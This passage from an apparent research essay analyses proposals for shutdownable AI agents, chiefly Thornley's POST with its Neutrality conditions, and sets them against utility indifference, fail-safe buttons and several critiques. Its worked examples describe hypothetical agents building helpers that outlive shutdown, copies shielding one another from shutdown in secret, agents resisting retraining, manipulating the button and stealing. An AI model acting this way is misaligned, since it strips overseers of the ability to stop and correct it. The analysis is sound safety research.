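where Rᴺ rewards its normal task and Rˢ penalises it for failing to shut down. It imagines being told to continue and being told to stop, and it prepares for both without gaining anything by influencing which instruction it gets. Like Neutrality+, this adds up scores for different cases and ignores how likely the agent makes each one.

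The important difference is that the agent imagines the instruction to shut down, not the shutdown. If a wire between the request and the halt is broken, the agent fails to shut down in the imagined case where someone tells it to stop, and it incurs the penalty. It will therefore mend the wire if the penalty is greater than the utility it would lose by repairing it. It has no such reason to mend a fault that stops people from making a request, and Carey and Everitt note that it also has no incentive to keep them properly informed. Still, this is more than POST provides, so Thornley's comparison would favour his proposal less if he had made it with causal indifference. His proposal has the advantage of including a training method, whereas Armstrong's and Holtman's designs specify a utility function without explaining how to instil it.

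### A button that fails safe

Developers can also build the button so that most faults shut the agent down. Holtman describes a control centre that regularly sends the agent a signed message giving it permission to continue. If the messages stop, the agent treats the button as pressed. People can press the button by telling the centre to stop sending them, and a cut cable or a failed transmitter has the same effect.

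This scheme suits a neutral agent well. Its obvious weakness is that an agent could steal the signing key and send itself permission. Holtman proposes to prevent this by making the theft take a lot of resources. A neutral agent has little reason to try, because stealing the key would use up resources and only let it run longer. The scheme also covers many of the faults that a neutral agent would leave unfixed. Operators would notice these faults quickly, since they would lose the agent's services until they fixed them.

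The drawback is that the agent will sometimes stop when nobody wants it to, and it won't give anything up to keep the messages arriving. Operators have to maintain the link themselves or train the agent to do so. They also have to inspect the program that checks the messages, because if it gets stuck letting the agent continue, the button is broken again and the agent has no reason of its own to report it.

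## Successors, sub-agents and changes to the agent's own preferences

Switching off an agent achieves little if other agents keep running, or if the agent has already turned itself into one that resists. The 2015 list requires a corrigible agent to build only agents that obey shutdown commands and to stay corrigible as it changes. Neutrality gives an agent no general reason to build obedient helpers. It gives the agent more reason to stay neutral, because a neutral agent usually does worse by its own standards if it stops being neutral.

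### Obedient machinery at a price

In the heavy-machinery case of Soares and colleagues, the agent could write its software so that the machines halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button, but writing it that way takes some time and computing power. Theorem 6 of their paper shows that an agent with utility indifference won't spend any time or computing power on this.

Write vₙ for the value of an action by the agent's normal goals if nobody presses the button, and vₛ for its value by the shutdown goals if somebody does. Let a be writing ordinary software and b be writing obedient software, with

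vₙ(a) − vₙ(b) = ε > 0 and vₛ(b) − vₛ(a) = δ > 0.

The agent chooses a, however small ε is and however large δ is.

Suppose the ordinary software is worth 10 if nobody presses the button and −1,000 if somebody does, because the machines keep running and wreck the site. The obedient software is worth 9.99 without a press and 0 with one. After a press, the agent gets the shutdown value plus the correction f, which is −1,000 + 1,010 = 10 for the ordinary software and 0 + 9.99 = 9.99 for the obedient software. The correction cancels all the damage, so the agent chooses the ordinary software to gain 0.01.

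Soares and colleagues add that Armstrong's version of utility indifference avoids this failure, but that his agents still act as if they held false beliefs and so take bad gambles.

A neutral agent makes the same choice without any compensation. Suppose a paperclip agent needs new machines, and testing that they obey shutdown commands reduces its output by 0.1 paperclips. It makes 1 paperclip over a short life and 3 over a long one with machines that ignore the commands, but 0.9 and 2.9 with obedient machines. Neutrality therefore requires it to build machines that ignore the commands. If both kinds took the same resources, it would choose at random, and if obedient machines took fewer, it would always build those. Operators can sometimes make obedient machines take fewer resources by supplying a tested shutdown module and refusing to connect machines that lack it.

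Soares and colleagues mention that an agent's extra effort on an obedient sub-agent may help convince its programmers that the agent is corrigible, which makes them less likely to press the shutdown button. An ordinary maximiser that wanted to keep running might make the effort for that reason, but a neutral agent wouldn't, because it places no value on a later shutdown.

A machine that an agent builds to keep the agent running is a separate case, because building it is a way of resisting shutdown. The robot that an agent builds before a coin toss is an example.

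### A helper that outlives its maker

The agents discussed so far care only about what happens while they run. An agent that also cares about what happens afterwards is a harder case.

Suppose the paperclip agent makes 1 paperclip in the first timestep and 2 in the second, if it is still running. It can give up 0.5 paperclips to build a helper that makes 2 paperclips in every timestep from the second onwards. An obedient helper stops when people shut down the agent. By giving up another 0.2 paperclips, the agent can put the helper on a distant server with its own power supply, where it will run for three timesteps after the agent stops.

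| Option | Made by shutdown, if early | Made by shutdown, if late | Made in all, if early | Made in all, if late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No helper | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Obedient helper | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Surviving helper | 0.3 | 4.3 | 6.3 | 10.3 |

An agent that counts only the paperclips made before its own shutdown won't build the surviving helper, because the obedient one is better by 0.2 at each length. An agent that counts every paperclip finds the surviving helper better than either alternative at each length, so Neutrality requires it to build that one, even if the extra equipment used up 5 paperclips. The usual argument that resistance wastes resources doesn't help here, because the surviving helper is worth the resources by the agent's own standards.

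The agent doesn't resist anything in this example. People press the button, the agent halts, and paperclip production goes on. The same happens in Ryan Greenblatt's example in the comments on Thornley's 2024 post, where an agent secretly builds a successor. Once the successor exists, shutting down its maker makes no difference to the long-run number of paperclips. Greenblatt even supposes that the successor is neutral about its maker's button, but it has no button of its own.

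Whether a POST-agent would count paperclips made after its shutdown depends on what it learned. Formally, a trajectory ends at shutdown, so it excludes later events. But Thornley also describes the paperclip agent as preferring whichever of two same-length trajectories results in more paperclips, and paperclips that a helper makes next week also result from the trajectory. If nothing in training happened after shutdown, an agent would have earned the same reward under either reading of the goal.

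### Training an agent not to look past its shutdown

Thornley thinks developers will have to train agents to value building only corrigible sub-agents, much as they will have to train them to value repairing the button. He also thinks developers will need some way to train agents not to care about what happens after their own shutdown. Obedient and disobedient sub-agents behave much the same until people want them to stop. A neutral agent expects people to shut it down soon after that point, so if it doesn't care what happens after its shutdown, it doesn't care about the only period in which the two kinds of sub-agent differ. It then has little reason to prefer disobedient sub-agents, or to pretend during training that it has already learned to build obedient ones.

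Ordinary reinforcement learning partly trains the agent to care only about what happens before shutdown, since reward stops when a run stops. To rule out a goal that extends past shutdown, developers would also need exercises in which the agent can give something up during its run for results that arrive after shutdown, and they would have to give no reward for those results. The behaviour is fairly easy to score, because developers know when the run ended and what the agent had produced by then. The main danger is that the agent might already care about the distant future before the exercises begin, which would give it a motive to hide this during them.

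Users complicate matters because they mostly want work that lasts. A program that an agent finishes in the evening should still run the next morning. Developers could reward the state of the work at the moment of shutdown, for example by checking whether the program passes its tests. But if they score that state by how much it is likely to produce later, the agent can raise its score by leaving a sub-agent running, which gives it a reason to care about what happens after shutdown. To avoid this, developers would have to give credit only for finished work and not for sub-agents that are still running.

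Thornley's argument also assumes that people who want to stop a helper will stop its maker at about the same time, which often won't be true. Suppose there is a 50% chance that operators find a fault in the helper and try to halt it alone before it makes anything. Over a long life, the agent then expects 3.5 paperclips with an obedient helper and 4.3 with one that can't be halted. Over a short life, the figures are still 0.5 and 0.3. Neutrality doesn't settle the choice, but Neutrality+ with equal exchange rates does, because the two figures add up to 4.0 for the obedient helper and 4.6 for the one that can't be halted. The agent therefore builds the one that can't be halted, even though it doesn't care what happens after its own shutdown.

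Operators could remove this incentive by shutting down the maker whenever they want to stop one of its helpers. A late shutdown would then mean that nobody had tried to stop the helper, so the obedient helper would again be better by 0.2 at each length. But one faulty script would take the whole agent out of service.

### Copies and altered copies

In the 2025 paper, Thornley offers a more optimistic argument. The easiest agent for an AI system to build is a copy of itself, since copying a network means copying a long list of parameters. An exact copy has the same preferences, so it is neutral too. To build a capable agent that wasn't neutral, the original would have to change the parameters in a way that removed the neutrality but kept the abilities. That would probably require training, and the original would then face its own alignment problem, because the new agent might not do what the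 original wanted.

This is a good argument about agents that reproduce by editing their own parameters, but much of what an agent builds is nothing like a copy. A crane controller, for example, has no preferences and won't respond to the shutdown signal unless somebody writes the code to receive it, so failing to shut down is the default and takes no skill. An agent could also hand work to another company's model that never had preference gaps. Even an exact copy can be out of the operators' control if it runs on a server they don't know about. It won't resist shutdown, but nobody will send it the signal.

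Thornley adds that people can watch for and train against the creation of non-neutral agents much more easily than they can cover every kind of resistance. That seems right for large models, because a training run takes a lot of computing power and leaves records, whereas a manipulative sentence may leave no trace. Small programs are harder to monitor, because a software agent may start hundreds of them in a day. For these, the better safeguard is to run the agent in an environment that, when it shuts down the agent, also ends every process the agent started. Escaping from that environment would take resources, and an agent that didn't care about later events would gain nothing by it.

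### Whether to demand obedient sub-agents at all

Thornley explains his focus on shutdown, rather than corrigibility more widely, by referring readers to Rubi Hudson's *Simplifying Corrigibility – Subagent Corrigibility Is Not Anti-Natural* (2024). Some writers call corrigibility "anti-natural" because letting people stop you conflicts with pursuing almost any goal. Hudson argues that building corrigible sub-agents is not anti-natural, because developers can make it one of the agent's goals, so the definition of corrigibility doesn't need to include it.

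Hudson seems right that the two problems differ in kind. An agent can rank worlds by whether its helpers obey, just as it can rank them by how many paperclips they contain, and no theorem rules this out. Soares and colleagues would object that this is the penalty approach again, with the same risk of loopholes. For instance, the agent might build something that doesn't quite count as a new agent.

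The search for loopholes is a large worry if the agent looks past its own shutdown, but a small one otherwise, because the agent then has little to gain. In the helper example, an agent that counts every paperclip gains 5.8 at each length by choosing the surviving helper over the obedient one, so an aversion to disobedient helpers would have to be worth more than that to prevent the choice. If the agent counts only the paperclips it makes before its own shutdown, the obedient helper is already better, and in the machinery example an aversion worth slightly more than 0.1 paperclips is enough.

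The requirement is still necessary, because people who can stop an agent but not its helpers lack control. Hudson's argument is only about where the solution should come from.

### Whose shutdown counts

Companies often run many copies of a model at once, and POST doesn't determine which of them an agent should count as itself. Suppose two copies, A and B, both want more paperclips in total, and each is neutral about when it is shut down itself. Operators are about to stop B, which would otherwise make 2 more paperclips in the second timestep. A can prevent this by giving up 0.1 paperclips. Doing so lowers A's total from 1 to 0.9 if A is shut down after the first timestep, but raises it from 3 to 4.9 if A is shut down after the second. With equal exchange rates, A protects B, and B would do the same for A. The pair therefore resists shutdown even though neither copy gives up anything to delay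 its own shutdown.

A commenter on Thornley's post describes a similar arrangement, in which two agents agree to pay each other to resist shutdown. Thornley replied that the concern didn't seem too exotic, but that a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to hide its offer. People could therefore notice the offer and shut the agent down, leaving nobody to pay the other agent. This reply is weaker for copies that share a goal, because they need no payment. If A has already moved B to a safer server, shutting A down doesn't undo the move. If people would undo any protection they noticed, A also has a reason to protect B in secret.

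Developers could instead train each agent to treat its life as lasting until every copy of it, and every helper it has built, has halted. That would deal with the surviving helper, because the helper's extra timesteps would only lengthen the agent's life, and a neutral agent wouldn't give up 0.2 paperclips for that. But the change makes things worse when operators want to stop one copy and keep the rest. Stopping one copy would no longer count as a shutdown, so the agent would guard against it as it guards against traffic accidents. The change also makes POST less simple. Developers can easily see when a run ended, but they may struggle to tell whether the last script has stopped, or whether a script counts as a helper.

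Another commenter suggested that shutting down an agent should automatically shut down everything it has created, because otherwise people might have to press a separate button for each of a robot's nanobots. Thornley called the point important and said he wasn't fully satisfied with his own proposal for handling it. Any design would benefit from a single shutdown signal that reaches every copy and helper, but a neutral agent has no reason of its own to connect its helpers to that signal.

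Neutrality does not meet the requirement that an agent pass shutdownability on to the new agents it creates. It ensures obedient helpers only when obedience is the better choice however long the agent runs before shutdown. Operators can often arrange this for software on their own machines, but the condition fails if the agent cares about what happens after it has stopped.

### Trades that leave an agent worse off

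The requirement also covers later versions of the agent. Critics have long argued that a capable agent would get rid of incomplete preferences because they expose it to money pumps.

Suppose a money-making agent is certain how long each available run will last. It holds a short run that earns $3. Someone offers to exchange this for a long run that earns $5, and then offers to exchange the long run for a short one that earns $2. The agent has no preference between the runs in either trade, so it sometimes accepts both and ends up with $2 when it could have kept $3. If it decides each trade by tossing a fair coin, this happens a quarter of the time. An agent that noticed this risk might fill the gaps in its preferences to avoid it, and would then care about when shutdown came.

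Thornley replies that the agent can protect itself by *resolute choice*, making a plan and sticking to it. At the outset it rules out ending with $2, since it prefers $3 at the same length. It picks at random between the other two outcomes, and if it picks the long run, it refuses the second trade. Some philosophers, including Johan Gustafsson, consider this irrational because it makes an agent's preference between two options depend on what happened earlier. Thornley answers that developers need agents that can make plans and keep to them, which is plainly possible, whether or not those agents are rational in that sense.

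*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) develops this reply into a set of theorems. Some money pumps compel an agent to accept a loss because it prefers each trade to refusing, while others, including the one above, only permit the loss. Petersen calls an agent *invulnerable* if it avoids both kinds. Under his proposed choice rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent discards any plan still open to it that is worse than another open plan. If several remain, it also discards any that is worse than a plan it could have followed earlier. An agent holding the long run refuses the $2 trade because it could once have had $3.

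Petersen proves results for each of the standard ways of planning:

- A *naive* agent picks an acceptable plan and reconsiders at every step. With the rule, it is invulnerable when it knows what will follow from its choices. It is also invulnerable under uncertainty, as long as the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
- A *sophisticated* agent predicts its own later choices and works backwards from them. With the rule, it is invulnerable even without that restriction. Without the rule's memory of earlier options, it may not be.
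- A *resolute* agent is invulnerable by definition, since it never departs from a plan that was acceptable at the start.

Operators may press the shutdown button today because of what they think the agent plans to do tomorrow, and Petersen's result for naive agents doesn't cover such cases.

The theorems counter the claim that preference gaps alone make an agent exploitable, but they don't show that a neutral agent can't be exploited. For uncertain choices, they represent the agent by a set of value functions, each of which averages over outcomes according to their probability. The agent prefers an option only if every function ranks it higher. A neutral agent doesn't fit this model, because with gaps as wide as POST requires, some of the functions would have to value a long life enormously and would rank resisting shutdown above allowing it. Petersen says in the comments that he hadn't yet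 worked out how an agent would behave if it followed his rule and all of Thornley's conditions together.

### Sub-agents that make deals

Petersen wrote partly in answer to John Wentworth and David Lorell, who had argued that agents with incomplete preferences follow strictly dominated strategies, meaning strategies that are worse than some other available one. On Petersen's account, their argument depends on an agent that looks only one step ahead and keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative. Such an agent, holding a $3 short run, would never accept a $5 long run, even if it could then exchange that for a $4 short run, so it would forgo a certain gain of $1. An agent that looks ahead and will sometimes accept an exchange when it prefers neither option needn't forgo that gain. Petersen's reply is convincing against the general claim that avoiding dominated strategies requires complete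 preferences.

Wentworth raised a more troubling version in the comments on Petersen's post. He pictures the agent as two sub-agents, one that cares only about worlds where people press the button and one that cares only about worlds where they don't. The two might trade, agreeing to cause the press when that would go especially well for the agent and to prevent it when staying on would. Petersen replied that his theorems don't rely on sub-agents and that they rule out any commitment that would leave the agent better off than the plan it already follows. He asked for an example.

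A coin toss illustrates the disagreement. After heads, an early shutdown leaves the agent with 10 paperclips and a late one with 2. After tails, these figures are reversed. If the agent leaves the odds of early shutdown at 50%, it averages 6 paperclips whether shutdown is early or late. If it arranges in advance for a 90% chance of early shutdown after heads and a 90% chance of late shutdown after tails, it averages 9.2 in either case. Both sub-agents would accept this arrangement, and Neutrality requires the agent to make it if doing so uses up less than 3.2 paperclips at each length.

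Petersen is right that a planner would not miss any improvement here, because an agent that chose among whole plans would adopt the deal between sub-agents at the start. That plan is still a problem for shutdown, as Wentworth argues, because it consists of manipulating the button. The deal is a form of news management, so the defences against news management also apply to it.

### Whether past choices fill the gaps

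An agent that remembers its earlier options escapes money pumps, but its memory also restricts its later choices. Once the agent in the trading example has given up a $3 short run for a long one, it always refuses a $2 short run. To an observer it seems to prefer the long run, although it has no preference between the two. Petersen and Thornley call this *trammelling*. Thornley concedes that an agent facing a wide enough variety of choices would eventually behave as though its preferences were complete.

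In a passage written with Eric Chen, Petersen argues that trammelling doesn't occur when an agent knows which choices lie ahead, or can at least assign them probabilities. They compare such an agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict that it will end up there, but it picked that direction arbitrarily and could have gone to the water instead.

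In the remaining cases, the agent meets choices it had never considered. Petersen proves that if these choices bring no new outcomes, the agent's choice stays as open as before. If they do bring new outcomes, some trammelling can occur, but it is limited. If the outcomes are sorted into classes so that the agent can compare any two outcomes within a class and none across classes, its choice remains arbitrary among at least as many outcomes as there are classes. For a POST-agent, the natural classes are the trajectory-lengths, so the best trajectory of each length stays open to it however many choices it has made. The proof assumes transitivity and leaves out chance events, which real agents meet constantly. Petersen presents the argument about known choices as conceptual rather than formal.

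Wentworth still worried that an agent that picks a plan at random, and then acts on it as if its preferences were complete, might pick the plan in which nobody presses the button and then stop the operators from interfering. Petersen answered that having incomplete preferences at the start keeps the agent from wanting to shift the odds of the button being pressed, and that Thornley's other conditions govern what it does afterwards.

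If a competent agent gives every run length some probability, none of its plans guarantees a long run, and Neutrality forbids it to give anything up for better odds of one. Trammelling is then mostly harmless. It becomes dangerous if a trained network treats small probabilities as zero, because the agent might then commit itself to a long run and defend that choice.

### Whether a neutral agent has reason to stay neutral

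Thornley worries that an agent's usual reason to protect its goals doesn't extend to gaps in its preferences. If an agent has no preference between X and Y and later comes to prefer X, it will always choose X where it used to choose either, so its earlier preferences give it no reason to prevent the change. Filling the gaps is also one way to avoid money pumps. He tentatively answers that changing its own preferences would use resources without improving results at any trajectory length, so a neutral agent wouldn't do it.

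A stronger answer, at least for the gaps that concern shutdown, is that Neutrality itself gives the agent a reason to keep its current preferences. Suppose the paperclip agent could become an agent that prefers long lives, without using any resources. Its later self would give up a paperclip to resist shutdown and would make 0 or 2 paperclips where a neutral agent makes 1 or 3. The present agent considers that worse at each length of life, so Neutrality requires it not to change. The agent may have no reason to protect its gaps between lives it would get for certain, but Neutrality is a firm preference between uncertain options, and the agent protects it for the same reason it protects its preference for paperclips.

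The same reason can make the agent resist correction. Suppose people plan to retrain it while it is running so that it makes staples in the second timestep. It would then make 1 paperclip over either life, but it could make 0.9 or 2.9 by giving up 0.1 to prevent the retraining. With equal exchange rates, it prevents the retraining. Developers can avoid this conflict by shutting the agent down before they change it, provided that it counts the shutdown as the end of its life and doesn't care what its successor makes.

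### The violation of Independence

A neutral agent has one standing reason to change itself, because its preferences violate Independence, not because they have gaps. In Thornley's example, the agent prefers X, which is like allowing shutdown, to Y, which is like resisting it. But it prefers Y while there is an even chance that Z, a poor long life, will replace whichever it chooses.

A trader could exploit this. Suppose the agent holds X, and a coin toss will decide whether Z replaces it. With equal exchange rates, the agent would give up 0.4 paperclips before the toss to exchange X for Y. If Z didn't come up, it would give up another 0.4 to exchange Y for X. It would end up 0.4 or 0.8 paperclips worse off than if it hadn't traded. To protect itself, it might alter its preferences so that it still favoured Y after the toss, and it would then resist shutdown.

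Thornley acknowledges the concern and gives much the same replies as for managing the news, adding that agents will probably find modifying their preferences difficult and resource-intensive. That addition is reasonable for agents that can't train models, but less convincing for agents that do machine-learning work, which might fine-tune a copy of themselves as a routine task.

Resolute choice, Thornley's protection against the $2 trade, does harm here, as it does with news management. An agent that sticks to its plan keeps Y after the toss and resists shutdown. A sophisticated agent does better because it foresees that it would change back, so it refuses to give anything up for Y. It loses nothing to the trader and still allows shutdown.

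Petersen's rule suits such an agent because it makes earlier options matter only where present preferences leave a choice open. Earlier options settle the $2 trade, where the agent has a gap. After the toss the agent prefers X outright, so the rule does not require it to choose Y. Developers who want the gaps to last should therefore train agents to predict their own later choices and to use the past only to break ties. They should not train agents to keep every plan they make.

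On that condition, a neutral agent preserves its neutrality as long as it has no easy way to bind or rewrite itself before it learns some important news. The condition covers only changes that the agent chooses to make, so developers still have to check that later training doesn't gradually remove the gaps.

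## Pursuing goals while the button is unpressed

The last requirement can be read strictly or weakly. The 2015 desideratum requires the agent to otherwise maximise its normal utility function Uₙ. On the strict reading, until someone presses the button, the agent must make the same choices as an ordinary maximiser of Uₙ, except that it leaves the button alone. Thornley's version requires only that the agent pursue goals competently. A neutral+ agent can do that, but it chooses differently from an ordinary maximiser whenever the likely time of shutdown should affect the plan.

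### Investing for later

Thornley argues that neutral+ agents can be patient. His main example is a choice between Exploit, which earns $1 at once, and Invest, which earns $3 a timestep later if the agent is still running. With a 1% chance of shutdown in between, investing yields $2.97 on average, so an ordinary maximiser invests. A neutral+ agent with equal exchange rates also invests, because it scores Invest at 3 and Exploit at 2. Neutrality alone doesn't settle the choice, so an agent that had learned only neutrality would sometimes exploit. Making the agent useful therefore requires more of Thornley's premises than making it allow shutdown.

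The result also depends on the exchange rates. The agent invests only if developers have trained it to act as though the chance of early shutdown were less than two-thirds. Equal rates work well here but badly over longer periods. Suppose a life can last from one to ten timesteps, and the agent can give up $1 at the first timestep for a larger sum at the tenth. With a 1% chance of shutdown after each timestep, an ordinary maximiser accepts if the later sum is more than about $1.10. An agent that weighs all ten lengths equally needs more than $10, because it loses the dollar at every length but receives the later sum only in the longest. To avoid this, developers would have to give long lives much more weight.

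No fixed set of weights suits every situation. Suppose operators announce that they will probably replace the server tonight, which raises the chance of early shutdown to 99% whatever the agent does. Exploit is now worth $1 on average and Invest is worth three cents, but the neutral+ agent with equal rates still invests. Thornley compares the agent to a person who is certain that they can't affect their chance of dying. That person would still change their plans after a bad diagnosis, but the agent keeps the weights it learned in training. Thornley criticises Armstrong's and Holtman's agents for making long-term investments even when they will very probably be shut down first. A neutral+ agent trained to expect a long life has much the same fault.

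Developers could let the weights depend on official shutdown notices, but the agent would then care whether operators issue them. Suppose a notice raises the weight on early shutdown from 10% to 90%, and the agent earns $1 if it is shut down early and $3 if it isn't. Its score is 2.8 without a notice and 1.2 with one, so it would give up some earnings to stop operators from issuing one. It seems safer for operators to change the task when they expect an early shutdown, for example by asking only for work the agent can finish before then.

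### Staying out of traffic

Thornley argues that an agent that gives up nothing to avoid shutdown can still be careful about accidents. In the example, a trash-collecting robot waits for a gap in the traffic before crossing. The design measures the length of the robot's life by when it receives the shutdown signal, so a crash doesn't shorten it. The same reasoning holds if the robot never receives the signal, since "never" counts as one more length.

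The example assumes that the signal comes at the same time whether or not a car hits the robot. In practice, operators would probably switch off a wrecked robot. Suppose they send the signal after the first timestep to 90% of wrecked robots and 10% of working ones, and otherwise send it after the fourth. The robot still has an even chance of being hit if it crosses, and it still earns 1 per timestep while it works:

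| Choice | Average total if the signal comes early | Average total if it comes late | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0.1 | 3.6 | 1.85 |
| Wait | 0 | 3 | 2.7 |

Crossing is now better at each length because most of the crashes fall in the short lives, where the robot had little to lose, and in most of the long lives it crosses successfully. Neutrality therefore requires the robot to cross, whereas an ordinary maximiser would wait.

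Operators can avoid this by collecting and repairing a wrecked robot without sending the signal, or by keeping the signal on the same schedule as before. Developers could also train the robot to dislike collisions. With equal exchange rates, a neutral+ robot would wait if it disliked a collision more than a loss of 0.7. Without such an aversion, the robot's caution depends on what people do after an accident.

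### Stealing for an extra dollar

Thornley acknowledges that neutral agents will be reckless, meaning that they will take a gain at each trajectory length even if it makes early shutdown very likely. In his example, an agent cares only about its user's bank balance. At the first timestep, it can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing. People will probably shut it down if it steals. If it is not shut down then, it earns another $100 before shutting down.

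| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Total if early | Total if late | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1% | $1 | $101 | $100 |
| Steal | 99% | $2 | $102 | $3 |

Stealing is better by a dollar at each length, so a neutral agent always steals. An ordinary maximiser works instead, which leaves the user $97 better off on average. The neutral agent would still steal if the later earnings were a million dollars, or if stealing brought in only one extra cent.

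The threat of shutdown therefore can't deter a neutral agent. This matters in ordinary work because people often discourage bad conduct by ending the relationship, as when a company dismisses a dishonest employee or a customer cancels a service that sends too much spam. The prospect of losing $100 of future business wouldn't stop the theft, but an automatic fine of $2 would, because the agent would pay the fine however long it ran.

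Outsiders could take advantage of this. Thornley's 2024 forum post lists as an open problem that other agents might be able to get neutral agents to do undesirable things for very little in return, though he had not yet thought much about it. Suppose a competitor offers the money-making agent one cent to publish something offensive that will almost certainly get it shut down. With the same odds and later earnings as above, the neutral agent accepts, whereas an ordinary maximiser would refuse anything below $98.

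### Whether a shutdownable agent has to be reckless

Thornley argued in the same post that an agent must have this fault if it is to allow shutdown. Suppose people dislike what the agent is doing and will almost certainly shut it down. The agent can Focus on its work and earn $2, or spend some resources to Disable the button and earn $1. With the same odds and later earnings as before, Disable offers the same lottery over money as Work, and Focus offers the same one as Steal. An agent whose preferences depend only on the money must treat the two pairs alike, so it leaves the button alone only if it also steals.

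From this he concludes that "shutdownable agents are necessarily reckless". That follows for agents that care only about the payoffs, but an agent can also care about what it does to get them. An ordinary maximiser would work and leave the button alone if its aversion to disabling buttons outweighed a gain of $97. Thornley doubts that developers could make such an aversion strong and general enough. His doubt is reasonable, because the aversion has to grow with the stakes. If the later earnings were a million dollars, the aversion would have to outweigh a gain of nearly $980,000. The recklessness argument doesn't appear in the January 2026 version of his paper, which relies on his other replies.

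One of those replies is that any agent short of full alignment will sometimes do things people dislike, but a neutral agent at least lets people stop it and retrain it. If the agent learns to dislike stealing enough that the value of Steal at the first timestep falls from 2 to 0, working becomes better at each length. The agent still prefers Focus to Disable, because neither involves theft. Developers can thus correct the recklessness without making the agent less willing to be shut down.

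The correction is also small, because a neutral agent stops stealing once its aversion to theft is worth more than a dollar, however much it could earn later. But it needs some aversion to every harmful shortcut that people would otherwise deter by threatening shutdown, while an ordinary maximiser needs only one very strong aversion, to resisting shutdown. Thornley's approach fails more safely. If developers overlook a shortcut, the agent takes it but still lets them switch it off, whereas they may be unable to switch off an ordinary maximiser whose aversion to resistance is too weak.

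Thornley says this partly removes the worry that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try". They would have to get only POST right the first time, and could then improve the agent's goals through repeated shutdowns and retraining. Retraining works for harm that people notice and can survive, but not if the reckless act is itself disastrous. A neutral agent has no reason to avoid such an act merely because it would provoke a shutdown. Agents that control dangerous equipment therefore need good goals before their first deployment, as they would under any other design.

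### The safety tax

Thorstad argued in June 2026 that POST training sacrifices too much performance. In his example, an agent collects coins in a small grid. A run lasts two timesteps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. A standard agent presses the button and collects both available coins, while an agent trained with DReST presses it only about half the time. Both can get the maximum usefulness score, because the measure compares each agent only with the best possible result for the run length it chose. The DReST agent's loss grows without limit as more coins are put within reach of the longer run. Thorstad calls this sacrifice of performance for safety a "safety tax".

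Thorstad is right that the loss has no upper bound in coins, but in this example an agent that chooses evenly between two lengths and does its best at each still gets at least half of what it could have had. A neutral agent in deployment can do far worse. In Work or Steal, it gets 3% of what an ordinary maximiser expects, and that share shrinks toward zero as shutdown after theft becomes more certain and the later earnings grow. Recklessness therefore supports Thorstad's objection better than the random choice he describes, which Thornley doesn't expect competent agents to show in deployment.

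Thorstad compares the agent to a tax-dodger who reasons that keeping the money is better whether or not he goes to jail. This comparison, too, is more persuasive as a point about usefulness than as a point about rationality. Thornley replies to such cases that the POST-agent doesn't prefer the longer life, so it has made no mistake by its own standards. But the user in Work or Steal does prefer a balance of $101 to $2. For the user, employing a neutral agent is like employing an accountant who always saves clients a little tax and doesn't mind whether they go to jail. The clients would have good reason to complain even if he were consistent.

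Ryan Greenblatt raised a similar worry in a 2024 comment on Thornley's post. He guessed that any absolute constraint of this kind might be crippling, though he said he was least certain about this point. Thornley replied that the constraint doesn't rule out long-term investments and asked for examples. Exploit or Invest supports that reply, but an agent that can plan a long project may still abandon it for a dollar.

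The size of the tax in practice depends on who can keep the agent running. A user who wants another hour of work can usually leave the agent on, so the agent doesn't need to secure that time itself. If shutdown means receiving a signal, the agent will also work to prevent crashes and lapsed server contracts, provided that these don't change when the signal comes. The tax still applies to what the agent itself must do to keep people willing to use it, such as avoiding offence and not stealing. The user may lose less in these cases than the examples suggest, because the examples assume that nobody replaces the agent. If operators can restart a retrained version the next morning, the user loses a day's earnings rather than the whole $100.

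Thorstad accepts that some safety taxes are justified, such as those that come with protecting privacy. He objects that this one may be unnecessary, because he thinks the argument that AI agents will widely resist shutdown is incomplete. That is a good reason not to use POST for every simple assistant. It is less persuasive for capable agents whose goals developers can't check, since the tax is smallest when those goals are bad. Users lose little if an agent pursuing something they don't want fails to keep itself running.

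### Bets that no shutdownable agent gets right

The strict reading faces a more general obstacle than the faults of Neutrality+. In *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* (2023), a forum writer called Audere considers two conditions on an agent with a utility function U that should not care whether some event happens, such as an early shutdown:

- **Sane pure bets:** if two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected U.
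- **Weak indifference:** if one action has a higher expected U than another given that the event happens, and also given that it doesn't, the agent prefers that action.

The first condition is part of what it means to maximise U, and the second is that the agent won't give up any U to change the odds. Audere proves that an agent satisfying both has circular preferences.

The proof uses a war that either Northland or Southland will win. An agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is a persuasive pacifist who will probably talk the country he visits into surrendering. He charges a small fee for carrying a bet against that country. The payoffs are:

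| Courier goes to | Bet on | Payoff if Northland wins | Payoff if Southland wins | Chance Northland wins | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

If the courier goes to Northland, sane pure bets requires the agent to bet on Southland, which is likely to win. Weak indifference then favours sending him to Southland with the same bet, because this saves the fee whoever wins. But if he goes to Southland, sane pure bets favours a bet on Northland, and weak indifference then favours sending him to Northland with that bet, which returns the agent to where it started. Audere shows that one can construct a similar problem for any utility function that distinguishes at least two outcomes.

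The theorem applies to neutral agents if we replace "Northland wins" with "shutdown comes early". Neutrality implies weak indifference whenever both outcomes are possible under every action, so a neutral agent must violate the other condition or have circular preferences. A neutral+ agent violates the other condition. With equal exchange rates, it scores the two bets without a fee at 1 each and the others at 0.8 each. It therefore picks a bet with an expected payoff of 0.1 over one with 0.8, even when the choice doesn't affect shutdown. Different exchange rates can correct one of these mistakes but not both. If the agent treats early shutdown as having a fixed 10% chance, it bets sensibly when that is the true chance and badly when the true chance is 90%.

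The theorem doesn't make the POST-Agents Proposal inconsistent, because Neutrality+ ranks same-length options by a single number, which rules out cyclic preferences among them. In 2024, Thornley thought the challenge was surmountable but said there was still work to do. His later paper doesn't cite the theorem, but Neutrality+ answers the challenge by identifying which condition to give up.

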